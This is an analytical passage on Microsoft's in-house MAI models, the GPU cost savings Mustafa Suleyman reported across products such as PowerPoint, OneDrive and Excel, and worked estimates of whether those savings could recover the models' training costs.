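Microsoft also judges its models by what they save inside its own products. When it reported its quarterly results on 29 July, Suleyman wrote that the company had shipped more than a dozen models since the previous quarter and that they used 50–90% less in GPU costs "in many cases". GPUs are the chips that run the models. His examples were:

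| Product | Microsoft's model | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PowerPoint | MAI Image 2.5 Flash | GPU costs up to 84% lower than with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | MAI Voice 2 Flash | GPU costs up to 89% lower |
| OneDrive | MAI Image 2.5 Flash | Up to 2.5 times the token efficiency; users save edited pictures 26% more often |
| Excel | A tuned version of MAI Code 1 Flash | Runs on older A100 or H100 chips |

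The Excel result could matter more than it appears to. If a model runs on chips that Microsoft bought years ago, the newest chips are available for customers who need them.

These are large savings, but Suleyman gives percentages rather than dollar amounts, and most of his cost figures are maximums. If images made up 5% of PowerPoint's AI bill, an 84% cut in their cost would lower the whole bill by about 4%. The figures also cover only the cost of running the models, not training them.

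On its earnings call for the quarter that ended in March 2026, Microsoft reported 40% better throughput for the models that Copilot used most. At constant hardware costs, that lowers the cost of each token by about 29%. The gain probably came mostly from running OpenAI's models more efficiently rather than from using MAI models, because Microsoft credited software and hardware improvements and didn't launch its first reasoning and coding models until June.

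Investors had given Microsoft's AI strategy little credit by the spring. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's share price fell about 34% in the five months after its October 2025 peak, even though Azure's AI revenue had more than doubled in a year. The market also barely reacted in October 2026 to news that Suleyman had told staff their model beat OpenAI's (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*).

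Whether the savings pay for the models depends on how often people use them. A model that saves one cent per request must handle seven billion requests to recover $70 million, roughly the estimated cost of Base 2's main run. Two million developers who each make 20 requests every working day would reach that total in about eight months. Dragon Copilot, which processed 28 million patient encounters in a quarter, would need more than 60 years at one request per encounter.
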